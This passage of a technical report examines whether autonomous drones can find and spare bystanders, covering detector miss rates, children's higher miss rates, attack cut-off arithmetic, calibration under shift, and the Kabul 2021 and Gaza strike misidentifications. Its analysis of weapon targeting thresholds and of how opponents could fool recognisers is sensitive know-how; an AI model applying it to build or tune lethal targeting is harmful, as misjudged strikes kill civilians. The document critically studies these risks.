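| Dust | 7–10% | 5–16% |
| Motion blur | 0–0.3% | 33–48% |
| Low light | 0% | 0% |

The low-light level corresponds to dim dusk, with about a twentieth of the original light. Results would still have been poor with a lower cut-off, because average precision, which covers all cut-offs, also fell to 1% or less.

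The darkness in this test was artificial, so the two researchers also ran one detector on 300 real night images from VisDrone. It found 2 of 759 people. They had no matching daytime images, and the detector had been trained on rural scenes, so darkness may not be the only reason it missed so many. Extra training on artificially darkened images raised recall at the strongest level of darkening to between 6% and 19%, but the retrained detector found only 4 people in the real night images.

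A thermal camera records heat, so it works without daylight. Its images usually have fewer pixels than an ordinary camera's, and a person stands out only when warmer or colder than the ground. On thermal drone images, Venkat and Anjali measured a recall of 54.5% for YOLO11n. Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber got a much better result for people under trees, finding 38 of 42 by combining many thermal images from different points along the flight path. The people had to keep still while the drone flew at about 35 m and 1 m/s, and a drone on an attack run has no time for such a survey.

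Blur gets worse as light fades because the camera needs a longer exposure. If a drone moves sideways at 20 m/s, the scene shifts by 40 cm during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second. At 3 cm per pixel, this smears everything over 13 pixels, nearly the full width of a person. The HERIDAL figure for blur in the table is so drastic partly because the artificial smear was 100 pixels long in that test and only 16 in SARD, although most people in both sets were of similar size in pixels.

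### Limits of a small onboard computer

Detecting people who appear small in aerial images takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues doubled the width and height of one detector's input images. Average precision over all ten object classes rose from 29.4% to 37.4%, but the computation grew almost sevenfold and the speed dropped from 52 to 12 images a second. At that speed, a drone flying at 30 m/s covers 2.5 m between images. They ran the detector on a desktop graphics card that draws far more power than a small drone can supply.

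Designers can reduce computation by having a detector examine only part of the image closely. LiG-DETR, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, magnifies the patches with the most fine detail. Magnifying a quarter of the patches instead of all of them raised its speed from 18 to 30 images a second but lowered its average precision for pedestrians from 34.9% to 31.8%.

Heat, weight and shared processors also limit detection. Chowdhury and Cleland-Huang, in *Engineering Challenges for AI-Supported Computer Vision in Small Uncrewed Aerial Systems*, describe putting a person detector on a search drone with an Nvidia Jetson, from an older generation of the same family as the computers in the Zaporizhzhia wreckage. The computer at first had too little power and quickly overheated. The detector and the autopilot competed for processing time, which made the drone fly jerkily, and detection was much less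 accurate than in the laboratory. Newer modules are faster, but the extra capacity helps bystanders only if designers use it for finding people rather than for speed or navigation.

### Children and other groups

The largest comparison of miss rates between groups comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images from four data sets. Two annotators independently labelled each pedestrian as child or adult and as male or female, and a third person settled disagreements. For skin tone, the team used existing labels for one of the data sets. The team left out people who were less than 50 pixels tall or largely hidden, so the test covers relatively easy cases.

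On average the eight detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and each detector missed children more often. At night the averages rose to 63.2% for children and 37.7% for adults. Only 591 of the roughly 20,000 people with an age label were children, but the difference between children and adults was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and data set.

Other differences were much smaller. The detectors missed 21.5% of women and 20.3% of men, a difference that could be due to chance. At night they missed 36.6% of women and 33.2% of men, and six of the eight detectors missed significantly more women. Average miss rates for people with light and dark skin were almost equal, at 30.2% and 29.7%.

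Li and colleagues suspect that children are harder to detect because they fill fewer pixels. If so, children should also be harder to detect from the air, where a child's 30 cm shoulders span ten pixels at 100 m and an adult's span seventeen. Nobody can check this with VisDrone because it has no age labels. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal detector for young pedestrians, notes that the usual street-level data sets also lack age labels.

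Better detectors show little sign of closing the gap between children and adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) had already found that all 24 leading methods of the time missed children more often than adults. Among the eight detectors that Li and colleagues tested, PRNet missed 61% of children and 45% of adults. Faster R-CNN was far more accurate, but it missed 26% of children and 5% of adults, so a child was still about five times as likely as an adult to go undetected.

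The evidence for the newest models is indirect. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) still describes children as harder to detect than adults, but cites other studies for this. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested YOLOv12, released in 2025, for differences by posture rather than age. Its largest version, at a cut-off of 0.5, missed people with straight, closed legs 15 percentage points more often than people in a walking pose. The gap was 2 points for the older Cascade R-CNN, which was trained specifically on pedestrians. YOLOv12 was not, so the training data may explain more of the difference between the models than the year of release.

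### Choosing the confidence cut-off

In the test by Khoshkdahan and colleagues, the largest YOLOv12 model missed 5.5% of pedestrians when they kept every detection, 19% at a confidence cut-off of 0.25, 27% at 0.5 and 51% at 0.75. The same trained model can therefore miss a few pedestrians or about half of them, depending on the cut-off its designers choose.

The right number depends on what each mistake costs. Let *m* be the cost of ignoring a real person and *f* the cost of reacting to a false alarm. If the confidence score is a true probability *p*, which a later section examines, the software should react whenever *pm* is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*. The best cut-off is therefore

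*f* / (*f* + *m*)

When a detector looks for targets, a false alarm may waste the drone or destroy the wrong object, while after a miss the drone flies on. If the false alarm is nine times as bad as the miss, the cut-off score for reporting a detection should be 0.9. When the detector looks for bystanders, a miss is worse because the person may die, whereas a false alarm stops the attack needlessly. If the death counts as 99 times worse than the needless stop, the cut-off should be 0.01. A person with a score of 0.32 would stop the attack under the bystander cut-off but go unreported under the target cut-off.

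Designers could run one detector with both a high and a low confidence cut-off, but the low one produces many false alarms. When Venkat and Anjali lowered the cut-off for YOLO11n on the HERIDAL dataset, recall rose from 45% to 53%, and false alarms almost doubled, from 0.87 to 1.68 per image. The detector still missed 47% of the people. At two images a second, it would raise about 200 false alarms a minute, many of them presumably repeat detections of the same rocks and bushes. A drone that broke off its attack for each one would seldom attack anything, so its users would have a strong reason to raise the cut-off.

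Changing the cut-off can't add information that the sensor never collected. According to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the autonomous weapons then in use generally recognised the signatures of objects such as missiles, tanks, ships and radars. Some home in on a radar's radio signal. Their sensors can be excellent at finding the radar but provide no data about a technician standing next to the antenna.

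## Telling a bystander from a fighter

Even if the detector finds every person near the target, the software must still decide which of them are bystanders. No sensor measures that directly, so the software has to rely on cues such as what people wear and carry, how they move, who is with them, where they are and what they did earlier. Judged by any one of these cues, some bystanders look like fighters and some fighters, often deliberately, look like bystanders.

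Most of the detailed evidence on such mistakes comes from attacks in which people, not software, interpreted the images. In *Above the law*, Krebs (2023) studied official investigations of four Israeli and US attacks that killed civilians after forces misread aerial images. These cases show which cues misled trained observers, but not how often such mistakes happen, because she chose attacks that had gone wrong and left good records.

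### Clothing, objects and movement

A uniform is a good cue if the fighter wears one and the camera can record it. Infrared cameras show heat but not colour. In October 2015 the crew of a US gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, at two in the morning and killed 42 staff and patients. Krebs notes that the infrared sensors could not show the flag that identified the building. A medic's coat and a soldier's jacket could also look alike in such an image. Clothing can mislead even in daylight, since an army medic wears much the same camouflage as the riflemen around him, and a farmer may work in an old army jacket.

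Fighters can also dress as civilians. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I forbids them to kill, injure or capture an enemy by pretending to be civilians, but the ban does not help a drone detect the disguise. If designers respond by making the software ignore civilian clothing, real civilians lose whatever protection their clothes gave them.

Even a visible weapon does not prove that someone is a fighter. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard his animals, and many harmless objects are shaped like weapons. On 5 January 2009, during an Israeli operation in Gaza, five men of the Al-Samouni family stepped out of a house to collect firewood. About 100 relatives had gathered in the house on the orders of Israeli soldiers. According to the Israeli military's investigation, its forces mistook the wood in a grainy drone image for rocket-propelled grenades. The shelling that followed killed two of the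 men and 19 other members of the family.

A grenade launcher is about a metre long and a few centimetres thick. At 9 cm per pixel, it appears as a streak about eleven pixels long and one wide. A branch can look the same, so a drone may mistake a bystander carrying one for a fighter. It may also mistake a fighter for a bystander if his weapon is in a bag.

Movement is no easier to interpret. On 16 July 2014 Israeli drone operators watched several figures run into a compound at Gaza's harbour, where intelligence had led them to expect Hamas fighters. Israeli forces fired two missiles and killed four boys aged 10 and 11. A naval intelligence officer testified that "a child and a man do not run the same way" and that he had felt these were adults. The only visual sign in the state's account was that the figures moved "swiftly". Krebs points out that children run around on beaches, while trained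 fighters may move slowly out of caution.

In Yellowstone Public Radio's *America used airstrikes to wage war with minimal risk to its troops* (2022), the reporter Azmat Khan describes Afghan villagers who ran into the desert to escape night raids. Villagers told her that the attackers treated running as evidence of guilt and struck the fleeing people from the air. Running is a poor way to identify fighters, because villagers also run from raids and a fighter can pass for a villager by walking.

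### Company, place and history

A fighter's companions are more likely than other people to be fighters, but they may also be his children, his prisoners, a taxi driver or refugees he is walking among. Judging people by their company also spreads errors. If software mistakes one bystander for a fighter and then labels the five bystanders he meets as fighters too, it has misidentified six people.

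The forces at Gaza's harbour mistook boys in the compound for Hamas because they believed that a fence and a guarded gate kept everyone else out. Krebs found no sign that anyone used the drone's camera to check for either. After the first missile killed one boy, the others ran onto the public beach. The drone operators asked over the radio where the compound ended, but apparently got no answer before the second missile killed three more.

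An ordinary street can also hide an attack. On 30 August 2021 a launcher in the boot of a Toyota Corolla fired rockets at Kabul airport, and the Islamic State group claimed responsibility. The launch site was close to the home of an aid organisation's director, whose family said they had lived there for 40 years, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *In U.S. drone strike, evidence suggests no ISIS bomb*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Until the rockets were fired, an overhead camera would have shown a common car in a residential area.

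What a person did over the previous hours or days is potentially the most useful cue, because it could distinguish mine-layers from farmers who look the same on the road. But a drone that arrives a few minutes before it attacks has no record of this. A longer record can also mislead, because a fighter may spend most of his day on ordinary errands, and a civilian's errands may look like preparations for an attack.

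### Surrender and injury

A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded still wears his uniform, and his rifle may be lying beside him. The people around him and his location also identify him as a fighter. To spare him, the software has to let a single gesture of surrender, or his inability to fight, outweigh all this evidence.

Raised arms, the usual gesture of surrender, are hard to see from directly overhead. At 3 cm per pixel, a man's arm about 70 cm long spans 23 pixels when he holds it out sideways. When he raises it straight up, it points at the camera and only his hand is visible, about three pixels wide. A lower camera angle shows the arms better, but an attacking drone may reach that angle only on its final approach, when it has little time left to turn away.

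The software also can't tell from a single frame whether a man is surrendering, waving, shielding his head or about to throw a grenade. The next few seconds may make it clear. Even if he is surrendering, the software has to keep tracking him, because he would lose his protection if he committed a hostile act or tried to escape. It also needs a rule for a man who raises his hands but runs when a shell lands nearby.

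Surrender is also harder to communicate to a drone than to infantry. A soldier can see whether infantry have understood him and try something else if they haven't, but he doesn't know which gestures a drone's software can recognise. If the examples of surrender in its training data mostly show people with raised hands, the network may fail to recognise that a man who kneels or waves a white cloth is surrendering.

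Wounded people have no agreed gesture to signal that they are injured. A man lying still on camera may be unconscious, dead, asleep, hiding or aiming a rifle. Watching him for longer may rule out some of these, but a small drone's battery limits how long it can wait. Movement isn't conclusive either, because a man too badly wounded to fight may still crawl.

Fighters sometimes pretend to surrender or to be wounded. Article 37 forbids this when they do it to kill, injure or capture an enemy. Soldiers who spare a fighter who is pretending may be killed. A drone has no crew to lose, which is a reason to have it break off an attack on weaker signs of surrender than soldiers would need. But a fighter it wrongly spares may later attack someone else.

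### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

The Kabul strike shows how observers can misread behaviour they have watched for hours. On 26 August 2021, during the US evacuation from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. The strike followed three days later. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing that his forces had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike, some of which conflicted (U.S. Central Command, 2021). The intelligence repeatedly mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

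On the morning of 29 August, as many as six Reaper drones watched a compound that analysts had linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A white Corolla stopped there at 8:52, and the military followed it for eight hours. Its driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old electrical engineer who had worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group, since 2006.

The table shows what the analysts saw, how they interpreted it, and what later inquiries found. The interpretations come from McKenzie's briefing, the investigation file that Krebs analysed, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*. Most of the facts in the last column come from the New York Times reporters, who interviewed Ahmadi's colleagues and relatives and obtained his office's security camera footage.

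| What was seen | How the military interpreted it | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| A man hands over a bag at the compound | A possible link to the airport bombing, in which the attacker used a computer bag | Ahmadi's boss had asked him to pick up a laptop |
| The car makes several stops, and men get in and out | An "evasive" driver moving members of an ISIS-K cell | Ahmadi was driving colleagues to and from work and on an errand |
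| Men carefully load heavy containers | Explosives | Water for his family, because deliveries to his neighbourhood had stopped |
| A gate closes behind the car and a man approaches it | A staging point for the attack and a co-conspirator | Ahmadi's home and his cousin Naser, a former US military contractor |
| A large fireball follows the missile | Explosives in the car | Most likely a propane tank behind the car |

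The missile hit at 4:53 p.m. It killed Ahmadi and nine members of his family, seven of them children. McKenzie said the team had fired then because the car was stationary and because they wanted to reduce the risk to civilians. The team had reported two adult men, one in the car and one beside it, but several children had run out to greet Ahmadi and climbed into the car.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, found a child in the footage from two minutes before the launch. The NZ Herald quotes him as telling reporters that the child was "100 per cent not obvious" to anyone who wasn't looking for one. He later said that four adults and two children were visible nine seconds before the launch, according to Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. Trees and an overhang hid part of the courtyard. One analyst noticed more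 movement from the house, but too late to react.

### Why eight hours of video did not correct the mistake

Said found that confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes, had contributed to the strike. In his account, the original error was probably linking the intelligence to that particular house and car. After that, even a nearby motorcycle seemed to fit, because the intelligence had mentioned one. Just Security points out that the Corolla is the most common vehicle in Afghanistan.

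An observation can help decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than under the other. The likelihood ratio measures this difference:

L = probability of the observation if the driver is an attacker / probability of the observation if he is an aid worker

Each independent observation multiplies the odds that he is an attacker by its L. If the odds start at 1 to 99 and analysts treat each of five observations as three times as likely for an attacker as for a bystander, the odds rise to 243 to 99, a probability of 71%. But if aid workers in Kabul collect bags, drive colleagues around and carry containers as often as attackers do, each L is 1 and the odds stay at 1 to 99, however many such observations the analysts make.

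The footage showed the Corolla spending about three and a half hours at the office of an American aid group. This could have lowered the odds that the driver was a fighter, but the team apparently didn't know whose office it was. Evidence from outside the video also had little effect. After commanders approved the strike, a new report indicated that the attackers would wait until the next day. According to Krebs, the team did not want to lose sight of the car and went ahead.

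Krebs cites an experiment that found a similar effect outside war. McGuirl, Sarter and Woods had people make decisions in a simulated emergency, using live aerial images and spoken and written messages. Participants trusted the images more than the messages, and nearly all missed important changes that appeared only in the messages.

Watching for longer can still help. McKenzie argued that commanders planning other strikes could take more time to learn a target's daily routine. Several days of video might have shown Ahmadi driving the same colleagues to the same office each morning. That would have been a different kind of evidence, whereas another hour of video of men loading containers would have added almost nothing.

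Software can also get stuck on its first judgment. If a tracker labels a car "target" when it first detects it and uses later frames only to follow the car, those frames can't change the label. A system that averages its scores over time can revise the label, but not if every frame shows the same ambiguous containers.

Said recommended a procedure in which someone challenges the first interpretation by asking "what else could it be?" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). A program could do something similar by scoring how well each observation fits several explanations. This would work only if the true explanation were among them, and few engineers would have thought to include an aid worker bringing home water.

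### Models that describe and reason about images

Multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text, might produce that explanation themselves. Such a model divides an image into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers and processes these lists together with the words of a question. Its output is text, so it isn't restricted to a fixed set of classes. Given a picture of men loading a car, it could suggest that they are carrying water, and it may have learned in training that water supplies often fail in wartime.

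There are good reasons to expect rapid improvement. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that the company's best model located photographs with a median error of 37 km. The strongest group of players of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game, had a median error of 151 km, though on different pictures. Locating a photograph without a map or a search engine requires combining small visual clues with knowledge of the world, which a detector cannot do.

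Models are also catching up with people on questions about everyday situations. SimpleBench, a text-only test, includes questions on social intelligence. Its makers used to say that ordinary people, based on a sample of nine, outperformed every model, but they have since crossed out that claim.

A model with a high average score can still make errors that matter for a drone. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average for the five fell to 86%.

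Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five recent models had failed, so these error rates don't represent everyday use. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. This is probably because reasoning can only use what the model has already extracted from the image, so longer reasoning won't recover a mug that the model overlooked.

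*HumanSightBench* (2026) found the same weakness with 2,876 questions on visual tasks that people do easily, such as reading text and tracking objects. Even with a small error rate, the chance of a mistake grows with the number of people in a scene. A model that judged each person correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors, would judge all 20 people in a street correctly only 54% of the time.

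Repeating a question catches some errors but not all. *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on satellite images of changing land, ran each question three times. The most consistent model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right all three times on 193 of 226 questions. On 13 it was right once or twice, so comparing its answers would have revealed a problem. On the other 20 it was wrong every time. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, was right all three times on only 93. The gap between them matters because the leading models run in data centres, while a drone without a radio link has to use a model small enough for its own computer.

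None of these tests measures how well a model can tell whether a person seen from the air is a bystander or a fighter. SimpleBench has no images, and *EarthRecord* is about land, not people. Together, the tests suggest that models have much of the general knowledge needed to interpret a scene but still sometimes fail to recognise what is in it.

### Which errors better models can remove

The errors in Kabul and Gaza had different causes, and a better model would have prevented only some of them.

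| Missing information | Was it in the drone's images? | What could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Children were in the Kabul courtyard | Yes, some were briefly visible | A check for children in every frame |
| The men in Gaza were carrying firewood | The images were too grainy to tell | A sharper camera, or the troops who had sent the family there |
| The figures at the harbour were children | The Israeli state says it was not | A view from the ground |
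| Ahmadi's containers held water | Only if the camera saw him fill them | The office's security camera |
| The building was an aid group's office | No | An up-to-date list of aid organisations' addresses |

Software has an advantage in the first case. Said excused the team because a viewer would have had to be looking for the child to notice it. A program can look for children in every frame, however confident everyone is about the target, and it doesn't get tired after eight hours. Better models should therefore prevent some deaths that human observers would not, if the camera's view is clear enough.

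The Israeli state maintained that its forces could not have recognised the boys at the harbour as children from the aerial images. The state had an interest in that conclusion, but a military expert who reviewed the footage also found it very difficult to recognise them as children. Photographs taken by journalists on the ground clearly showed children. If the state is right, its forces needed a different view of the beach, and using a better model to interpret the same images might not have helped.

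Records can provide some of the information missing from the images. A language model could compare the Corolla's stops with a list of aid offices, or find a late report that an attack had been postponed. But someone must first compile that list, and Just Security notes that the US military apparently lacked a complete one after 20 years in Kabul. A drone without a radio can use only the records its operators loaded before take-off.

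The containers are the hardest case. The office's security camera showed Ahmadi filling them from a hose. If the drones saw only men lifting heavy containers into a car, even the most accurate description of their video would have fit both water and explosives. A more capable model might make matters worse if someone first told it that the car belonged to ISIS-K, because it could write a convincing explanation for every stop. From such video, the correct answer to what the containers held is "unknown", and a model will give that answer reliably only if its developers have trained and tested it on images that don't contain enough information to tell.

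## Deciding when recognition may be wrong

Suppose a drone watches 1,000 people, 10 of them fighters and 990 bystanders. Its recogniser, the software that classifies each person, flags 95% of the fighters and only 2% of the bystanders as fighters. On average, it flags 9.5 fighters (0.95 × 10) and 19.8 bystanders (0.02 × 990), so about two in three of the people it flags are bystanders.

The recogniser correctly identifies 95% of fighters and mistakes only 2% of bystanders for fighters. But when there are 99 bystanders for every fighter, most of the people it identifies as fighters are bystanders. The share of fighters among the people in view is called the base rate. The table shows how the same recogniser performs in four places with different base rates.

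| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Bystanders flagged | Bystanders among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 19.8 | 68% |
| 100 | 95 | 18 | 16% |
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2.1% |
| 900 | 855 | 2 | 0.2% |

A developer who tested the recogniser near a trench and one who tested it in a village would report the same error rates, although a flag means something very different in the two places. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved how to correct a probability for a new base rate, provided that fighters and bystanders each look the same as before and only their proportions have changed. In terms of odds, the rule is

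new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

If half the people in the training data were fighters, a score of 95% means the odds that a person is a fighter are 19 to 1. In a district with one fighter per 99 bystanders, the same score means odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of 16%.

To make this correction, somebody has to know the base rate of fighters where the drone is flying. The Israeli forces at Gaza's harbour believed that only Hamas fighters could enter the compound, which amounts to a base rate near 100%. Software given that rate would have treated almost any running person as a fighter, even if the rest of it was well engineered.

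### The cut-off for an attack

Let *q* be the probability that a person is a bystander, L_b the loss from killing a bystander and L_f the loss from sparing a fighter. As with a detector's cut-off, the better choice is the one with the lower average loss, so the drone should attack only if

*q* < L_f / (L_b + L_f)

If killing a bystander counts as 100 times worse than sparing a fighter, the drone should attack only when the chance that its target is a bystander is below 1/101, or about 1%. It must then spare a man who is 95% likely to be a fighter, because there is a 5% chance that he is a bystander. Elkan makes the same point about credit cards, where a bank can be right to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate.

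The law gives no such ratio, but any cut-off implies one. A commander who sets the cut-off at 5% in effect treats killing one bystander as being as bad as sparing 19 fighters. Like any weighted objective, the formula also permits more risk for a more valuable target. If the cut-off is 1% for most fighters, it rises to about 9% for one who counts ten times as much. A strict constraint would fix the limit on *q* whatever the target's value.

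The recogniser in the example is far above the 1% cut-off in the village, and even where half the people are fighters it fails, at 2.1%. To pass in the village while flagging 95% of fighters, it could wrongly flag no more than about one bystander in 10,000.

The cut-off also requires accurate probabilities where data are scarcest. The software has to distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk, and the difference depends on the few bystanders who look almost exactly like fighters, such as a medic in camouflage or a soldier who has just dropped his rifle. If it correctly rates each of 100 people as 1% likely to be a bystander, there is a 37% chance that none of them is. If annotators also mislabel 2% of people, their mistakes can outnumber the cases that the engineers are trying to count.

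### How to measure calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A neural network may not be calibrated, because training mainly rewards it for ranking the right answer above the wrong ones.

To measure calibration, researchers sort a detector's results into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of results that were correct. Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, used 25 bins and the formula

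calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of detections in the bin) × |average score − share correct|

Suppose 800 of 1,000 detections have an average score of 0.95 and 93% of them are correct, while the other 200 have an average score of 0.60 and 40% are correct. The calibration error is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.056, or 5.6%.

This average can hide a serious fault. In *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation for Acoustic Pedestrian Detection* (2026), software that listens for pedestrians had an overall calibration error of only about 7%, yet when it predicted a pedestrian, it was right about 18% of the time. Its confidence was too high when it predicted a pedestrian and too low when it predicted none, and the two errors cancelled out within the bins.

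The formula also covers only the objects a detector has reported. A person it overlooks gets no score, so a detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss half the people in a street. A well-calibrated model can also be unable to tell fighters from bystanders. In the village of 1,000, software that gave everyone a 1% chance of being a fighter would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to attack.

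### How distribution shift breaks calibration

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. War causes it constantly, as the front moves to another region, snow covers the fields, people put on winter coats, a factory substitutes a cheaper camera, and shelling turns houses into rubble. A model's scores reflect how often certain visual features went with certain labels in the training data. After a shift, the same features can go with different labels, but the network still scores them as it did before.

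Height alone can make a drone's images differ from its training data. Chowdhury and Cleland-Huang cite a study in which detection of people became less accurate once the drone was more than 10 m above the ground, because most public training data consists of photographs taken at ground level.

Recognition also depends on the type of place. Panev, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models*, tested three designs of vehicle detector on 5,453 artificial aerial images in which they could vary the scene, season and weather. The detectors did worse on urban and industrial scenes across designs and training sets, and their weaknesses closely matched those on real images. The test concerned only vehicles, but poor detection in urban scenes matters because bystanders are most numerous in towns.

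Engineers can't easily predict which changes to an image will impair detection most. Vinaykumar and Kamasani added artificial smoke and dust to images, reducing contrast by almost the same amount. One detector found 39% of people in the smoke but only 6% in the dust. In one set of images, with low light reducing exposure to about a third of normal, a second detector found 45% of people and another found none, although it had done slightly better than the second in daylight.

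Bad conditions can also cause false alarms. Artificial glare on water raised one detector's count from 33 to 655. More often, though, bad conditions make detectors miss things. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026), which tested software for spotting drones in the air, found that every type of adverse weather lowered performance, mainly through missed detections.

A confidence cut-off also becomes unreliable when conditions differ from those used to set it. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, used clear daytime street scenes to set a cut-off so that a detector would miss at most 20% of objects. With the same cut-off, it missed 28–36% at night.

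The next table shows calibration error before and after a shift. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested two detectors for self-driving cars, one using cameras and one using a laser scanner, under ten kinds of disturbance such as heavy rain and snow. "Recalibrated" means they had corrected the scores using data from normal conditions. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tested a network that reads digits, also after calibration. The network learned from two collections of digit images and was tested on a third. The two works define the error somewhat differently, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

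| System | Familiar conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector, original scores | 8.6% | 13.0% |
| Camera detector, recalibrated | 3.0% | 7.4% |
| Laser detector, original scores | 15.5% | 22.5% |
| Laser detector, recalibrated | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Digit reader | 1.5% | 16.2% |

These are averages over many scores, so they don't show the error for a person the software rates as 1% likely to be a bystander. But a drone cannot rely on probabilities that are off by several percentage points to apply a 1% cut-off. The digit reader is the most worrying case in the table, because a person who can read the first two collections would hardly notice that the third was different.

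### Deliberately misleading images

In war, some shifts are deliberate. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report from the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, describes an experiment in which image classifiers mistook patterns that looked to humans like static or wavy lines for animals or other objects, with a stated confidence above 99.6%. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* warns that fighters could feed false or misleading data to an autonomous weapon that is hunting them. It also describes a demonstration in which software marked a tree and a person walking in a car park as identical targets, apparently without anyone trying to fool it.

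Deception undermines calibration in a way that weather does not. A measured error rate of 1% describes how often the software makes mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. An opponent who finds a kind of image that fools the software can produce it repeatedly, and the error rate for those images may be close to 100%.

Someone could even endanger bystanders on purpose by making a protected vehicle or building look like a target, so that the drone's owner is blamed for attacking it.

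### Recalibration, wider training and ensembles

Recalibration corrects a network's scores without changing the network itself. Engineers run the network on labelled images not used in training, record how often each range of scores was right, and replace each score with the observed frequency. If results that scored 0.9 were right only 70% of the time, 0.9 becomes 0.7. As the table shows, this helps considerably in familiar conditions and still helps after a shift, although the recalibrated detectors' errors more than doubled.

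When conditions change, a detector's earlier calibration goes out of date. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, notes that recalibrating without labels from the new conditions is difficult. People can label pedestrians in a new city from a self-driving car's recorded video, but labelling a drone's video of a new village requires knowing who was a fighter, which the video often doesn't show.

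Beemelmanns and colleagues partly avoided the need for new labels by adjusting the correction according to how much each detected object resembled those in the training data. When they trained the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, its calibration error was 3.6%, compared with 5.1% under ordinary recalibration. In bad weather, the error fell only from 7.4% to 7.2%.

Training a detector on the difficult conditions is another option, but it can make the detector worse in other conditions. Vinaykumar and Kamasani trained three detectors on artificially darkened images. In the 24 disturbed conditions that did not involve darkness, one detector improved on average, but another lost more than three percentage points of recall in 17 of them.

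An ensemble is a group of networks that judge the same image. Engineers usually train them on the same data from different random starting points and treat disagreement as a sign of doubt. Beemelmanns and colleagues used six networks per ensemble. In normal conditions, the calibration error was slightly higher than for a single network (9.1% instead of 8.6% for the camera version). They found that merging the six sets of boxes lumped neighbouring objects together in crowded scenes, so better merging might improve the result. Better merging would not help where all six networks had learned the same mistake from the same data.

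### Recognising unfamiliar images

A drone could also check whether what it sees is unlike its training data, and break off if so. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) distinguishes checks on a batch of images from checks on a single image. A batch check compares, say, the last few hundred frames with a reference set, so it can detect that the drone has entered a snow-covered region. It is less likely to detect one unusual person in an otherwise ordinary street, so the drone also needs a single-image check.

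Most single-image checks use the recogniser's own calculations. They raise an alarm if the network has low confidence in its label, or if its features, the numbers it computes to describe the image, are far from those of the training images. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither signal shows whether an image is unfamiliar. A network trained to distinguish cats from dogs may label an aeroplane a dog with high confidence, because its training did not require features that set aeroplanes apart.

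One experiment demonstrated the problem with a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then shown dogs. A common check based on features scored 0.537 at separating the dogs from familiar images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Larger models, more data and ensembles did not remove the underlying problem.

A recogniser trained on soldiers and farmers could fail in the same way with a firefighter. If it identified soldiers by their helmets and long objects, a firefighter with a hose would match the soldiers closely. The network would be confident and its features would look familiar, so neither check would raise an alarm. A false alarm is also likely, because the network may be unsure about a soldier half hidden by smoke even though its training data contained many such soldiers.

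Li, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, so they may still catch some mistakes. Shifts that engineers can name in advance are easier to detect. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a drone can measure the surrounding light directly, so it can easily avoid using a daylight detector after dusk. Fog is harder to detect. Taylor and colleagues tried to identify the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not isolate it.

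### Conformal prediction

With conformal prediction, the software returns a set of labels instead of just one, and the set can contain "fighter", "bystander" or both. It is the only remedy here with a mathematical guarantee about how often the set leaves out the true label.

1. Engineers collect *n* people whose true status they know and whom the model has not seen in training.
2. For each person they calculate a misfit, such as 1 minus the score that the model gave to the true label.
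3. They choose a permitted error rate α, sort the misfits from smallest to largest, and take the one at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. With 999 people and α = 1%, this is the 990th.
4. For a new person, the software keeps every label whose misfit does not exceed the limit.

The guarantee is

P(the set contains the true status) ≥ 1 − α

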